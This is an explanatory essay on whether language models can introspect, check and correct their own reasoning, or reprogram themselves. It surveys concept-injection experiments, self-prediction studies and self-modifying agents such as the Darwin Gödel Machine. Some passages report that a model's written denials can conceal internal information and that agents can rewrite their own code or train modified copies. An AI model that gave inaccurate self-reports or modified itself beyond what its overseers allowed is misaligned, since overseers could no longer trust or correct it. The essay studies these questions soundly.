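Suppose an agent repairing the online shop restarts the wrong server. People use "self-reflection" for three different things it might do next. It might report the internal state that led to its choice, which is introspection. It might go back over its diagnosis and correct the faulty step. Or it might revise its goals or its way of learning so that it handles such faults better in future. It is possible to have one of these abilities without another. For instance, a student can find a slip in her algebra without knowing what in her brain caused it.

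### Why predicting text doesn't teach introspection

Human writing is full of self-description, so a language model learns to produce sentences like "I had a hunch it was server 3". But the people who wrote such sentences were describing their own minds. The training text does not describe the model's activations, which are the numbers in the vectors it computes as it reads. The loss also does not directly reward the model for matching what it writes about itself to what is happening inside it. A model can therefore sound introspective without any access to its own states.

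Even a correct self-description may come from training data. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that calls itself a transformer because its developers trained it to, not because it inspected its architecture. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, therefore sets three conditions besides accuracy:

- The report must depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report.
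- The influence must run inside the network. A model that reads its last few sentences and concludes that it is obsessed with bread has only examined its output.
- The network must represent the fact about its own state before it reports it. If an experimenter stimulates a network until it completes "I am thinking about" with "love", the answer is accurate, but the network may have registered nothing about itself.

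A model that only imitates human self-description can draw only on text. An outsider with the same text should then describe the model equally well, so a model that describes itself better than the outsider does has some private source of information. A more direct test is to change one of the model's internal states without changing the text, and see whether its self-report changes to match.

### Predicting its own behaviour

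Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran the first kind of test. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 70B to answer questions about what it would do, such as what the second character of its answer to some prompt would be. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, a more capable OpenAI model, on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour, and repeated the experiment with the roles reversed. On kinds of prompts that neither model had trained on, each was better at predicting itself:

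| Target | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

More training did not close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from another model, none of which were about GPT-4o's own behaviour. GPT-4o's predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

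The researchers suggest that the network simulates itself, with earlier layers working out its likely answer and later ones extracting the second character. This would explain why the models could not predict the length of a response or the name of the main character in a story they would write. Such answers take many passes through the network, and the models had to predict them without writing anything first. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

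In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) object that GPT-4o may predict Llama badly only because the two models are so different. A fairer test would use an outside model almost identical to the one it predicts. They tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion weights, including versions of the same model that differed only in their random starting weights.

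For each minimal pair of sentences, they measured the model's preference directly:

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

For the earlier sentences about Mary's bike, this is about 4.2. The researchers also asked the model which sentence was better and measured how strongly it favoured one answer. If models introspect, a model's answers should follow its own probabilities more closely than they follow the probabilities of a nearly identical model.

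The researchers found no such advantage once they controlled for how similar the models were. On the 294 pairs on which the models disagreed, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. Word-prediction tests, some using nonsense sentences and random strings of words, gave the same result. Most models answered the grammar questions well, so the failure doesn't mean they misunderstood the questions.

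The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Before fine-tuning, Binder and colleagues' models did little better than always guessing the most common answer. Ordinary training therefore seems to leave models with little ability to predict their own behaviour, though they can learn to on simple tasks. Differences between models may explain part of the gap in the table, but not why GPT-4o's predictions tracked the change in its behaviour.

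### Planting a concept in the network

Lindsey's experiments change a model's internal state directly. He obtained a vector for "bread" by recording the model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average activations on prompts about other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into it, added the vector to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything.

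The model passed only if it reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. The order matters because the vector itself pushes the model towards talking about bread, which could be enough to make it say "bread". Answering "yes" to a question about its own state requires more than that push.

Claude Opus 4.1 passed about 20% of the time when Lindsey injected vectors at the most effective layer and strength. In 100 control trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The vectors did not increase its "yes" answers to unrelated questions, so they were not just making it more agreeable.

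The model still failed in most trials. In one trial where the injected concept was "ocean", its output was that it noticed nothing and that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". When Lindsey didn't explain the set-up and only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

In another experiment, closer to normal use, he inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's own reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident, but if he had added the "bread" vector to its activations before that reply, it tended to accept the word as intended. Its account of its intentions therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as the text of the conversation.

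*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a replication in open models, again with no false alarms on the standard prompt. It also traces the ability to preference optimisation, a later stage of training. The pretrained version of Google's Gemma 3 claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials with one and 42% of trials without, so its answers didn't indicate whether an injection had occurred. An OLMo model first distinguished the two kinds of trial after preference optimisation; supervised fine-tuning was not enough. The preference data didn't have to come from any particular subject, which suggests that the ability was a by-product of learning to choose between responses.

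The researchers also found part of the mechanism. Some features inside the network respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress other features that normally produce the answer "no". Naming the injected concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

Training may hide some of this ability. When the researchers removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that a model's output probabilities can reveal an injection even when the model denies it in writing. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it has no information about its state.

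### What does the model detect?

A model might detect that something is unusual without detecting that anyone has changed its activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by adding trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which had both detected injections, often labelled these trials as injections too.

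That mistake is understandable when the only choices are "injection" and "nothing", since the prompt does introduce a thought. But the models could not tell the two cases apart even when the researchers offered "manipulation of the text" as a third answer. Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models predict labels that researchers derived from the models' own activations. They found that a simple classifier could predict the labels just as well from the input words alone. When they used labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always choosing the more common label. Success on the original task was therefore not evidence that the models had access to their internal states.

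Their deeper objection is that even a perfect detector need not introspect. A one-line rule could flag an intervention whenever activations became unusually large, without representing anything about the network's thoughts. This is a fair objection to strong readings of "introspection". It matters less to someone who only wants reliable reports, just as a smoke alarm is useful without having a concept of fire. The more practical problem is that the wrong things trigger the models' reports.

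Reports can also be easy to produce. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave nine short sentences to OLMo 3, disturbed its activations on one of them, and asked it which one. They also trained a linear probe to identify that sentence from the activations at the point where the model answers. Random guessing would be correct 11.1% of the time.

| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
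|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 37.2% | – |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished pretrained model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Attention carries a trace of the disturbance forward even in an untrained network. The answer is easy to extract from the network long before the model can report which sentence was altered, so success does not require a broad ability to inspect its own processing. In the middle row, as with iGPT and the heron, the network holds information that it cannot report. The results also depend on the set-up. When the researchers disturbed a later layer, the finished model's accuracy fell to 37.7%.

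This is compatible with the finding that pretrained models can't detect injections. A model only has to compare nine sentences to choose the most disturbed one, but it needs a threshold for what counts as normal to decide whether an injection happened at all. Preference optimisation may supply something like that threshold.

### Internal states that models use without interference

In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a state that arises without interference, unlike a planted vector, which resembles nothing in a model's ordinary use. They presented the same text as the model's own message, the user's message, or the developer's instructions, and compared the activations. In their main test, 13 of 25 open models had a distinctive internal marker for their own messages. Seven of the 25 could also identify their own messages in their output,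 and all seven were among those 13.

The researchers then edited the mark in six of those models. Replacing it with the values for a user's message almost completely stopped the models from claiming their own messages. Adding it to a user's message made them more likely to claim that message, though the size of the effect varied widely. Random edits of the same kind had much less effect. The models' internal state therefore affects what they report, a causal link that imitation lacks. But the mark follows the label that the chat software gives a message, not who really wrote it, so a model can recognise a text it never produced as its own.

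*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, asks more broadly which internal states a model can put into words. Its method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how strongly each pattern of activations affects what the model later writes, averaged over many contexts (*Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the patterns the lens picks out.

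In Anthropic's example, once the concept "France" is active in Claude's J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. But most of what the model does, including grammar and simple factual recall, bypasses the J-space. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost more complex abilities.

If this is right, models can both report and reason with some of their internal contents, but they also do a great deal of processing that they cannot describe. It doesn't follow that a model represents those contents as its own states. A network can use "France" to find "Paris" without representing that it is thinking about France.

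### Checking and correcting reasoning

A model can correct its reasoning without access to its activations by rereading the steps it has written, just as an editor can find a mistake in someone else's proof.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews early attempts at self-correction, which went badly. Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, stopped producing improvements after a few rounds. In 2024 Jie Huang and colleagues found that models could not correct their own reasoning errors without outside feedback, and that their answers often got worse when they tried.

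It may seem odd that a second look should do harm, but a little arithmetic shows how it can. Suppose a model's first answer is right with probability p. When it reviews its work, it spoils a right answer with probability a and repairs a wrong one with probability b. Its accuracy afterwards is

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

If a model gets 70% of answers right (p = 0.7), then on review spoils 10% of the right ones (a = 0.1) and fixes 20% of the wrong ones (b = 0.2), its accuracy falls to 69%, because it has more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix. To avoid losing accuracy, b must be at least p/(1 − p) times a, which is 2.3 times here and 19 times for a model that is right 95% of the time. If a test reveals which answers are wrong, even without showing how to fix them, the model can leave the right ones alone, and its accuracy rises to 76%.

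Reinforcement learning can improve this balance. If the trainer scores only the final answer, an attempt in which the model corrects its own mistake scores as well as one with no mistake, and an attempt in which it replaces the right answer with a wrong one scores nothing. Training thus raises b and lowers a. After such training, models write long chains of reasoning that often include checks, retractions and second attempts.

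The early failures and this later behaviour are compatible, because the outside feedback now comes during training, when a program scores a great many of the model's attempts, rather than when the model answers. The model can then apply what it learned when nobody is checking its answers. As with agency, we should expect it to do this best on problems like those the program could score.

It is harder to tell how much such models gain purely from rereading their own work. OpenAI's agents may repair many of their mistakes on long tasks, but they also see error messages and test results. A cleaner test would remove the tools and compare a model's first answer with its final one.

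Rereading also has a limit that better training may not remove. *Latent Introspection* cites work from 2023 in which models made up explanations for answers that a biasing feature of the prompt had actually caused. A model can carefully correct such an explanation without addressing the cause, because the explanation never mentions it. Introspection would help with self-correction here, but it is currently too unreliable to help much.

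### Reprogramming oneself

Yudkowsky has described a mind more general than ours that would respond to an unfamiliar problem with "let me just go reprogram myself a bit". It would then be as well adapted to the new problem as to anything else.

Pope replies in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* that people already do something like this. They can't change their learning process much, but they can change what they learn from. Someone who faces an unfamiliar problem can read a book about it, talk to other people or run an experiment. Pope regards each as a deliberate change to one's own mind. He adds that the brain's design seems to constrain people less than one might think, since when someone loses a sense, the brain regions that served it take on other uses.

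Yudkowsky describes a mind that rewrites the recipe R, while Pope describes a reader that chooses the data D. Pope mainly argues that choosing D has a large effect, because he thinks powerful thinking comes mostly from simple learning processes applied to complex data. He also lists attempts to change R more directly, such as letting networks edit their own weights or training optimisers that then optimise themselves. He wrote in 2023 that most of these did not work very well.

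Pope's reply is convincing as an account of people, but it leaves a gap when applied to a language model. An agent can search for a textbook and choose which chapters to read, but unlike a person, it isn't lastingly changed by the reading unless someone trains it further.

Developers can close the gap by building systems that change themselves. Zhang and colleagues sort these by what they alter:

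| What changes | Examples |
|---|---|
| The prompt | Self-Refine, Reflexion |
| Stored notes and skills | SkillRL, AlphaApollo |
| The weights | GENOME |
| The program around the model | STOP, Darwin Gödel Machine |

The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites the code that tells its language model how to work. It takes its name from the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving the change is beneficial. Such proofs are infeasible in practice. Zhang and colleagues prove that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary change to a program is an improvement. Working systems therefore try each change and keep those that score well on tests, usually written by people.

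The tests therefore set the direction of change. A system that rewrites its own code to score higher on a programming benchmark has changed its methods, but people chose its goal. The Red Queen Gödel Machine also lets the evaluators change along with the agents they judge, within set limits. A user can give an ordinary model a new goal in the prompt, but the model hasn't revised its own goal in that case.

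Another danger of letting a model write its own training data is "model collapse". Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that successive generations of models trained on earlier models' outputs lose the variety of the original data. People who learn only from their own notes might have similar trouble. Pope's examples of books, conversations and experiments matter partly because they bring in information from outside.

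Zhang and colleagues distinguish getting better at a task from getting better at improving, and find no deployed system that has convincingly done the second. They suggest that sustained self-improvement requires a system to have an adequate description of itself, and that today's models lack one. There is no logical barrier to having one, because a theorem by Stephen Kleene implies that a program can obtain and use its own complete code.

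But an agent could get such a description without introspection. If it had access to its weights file and training code, it could study them with the tools outside researchers use, and it could train a modified copy even if it could not report any of its own activations. It would still need a way to tell whether the copy was better, and for goals that no existing test measures, someone would first have to decide what "better" meant.
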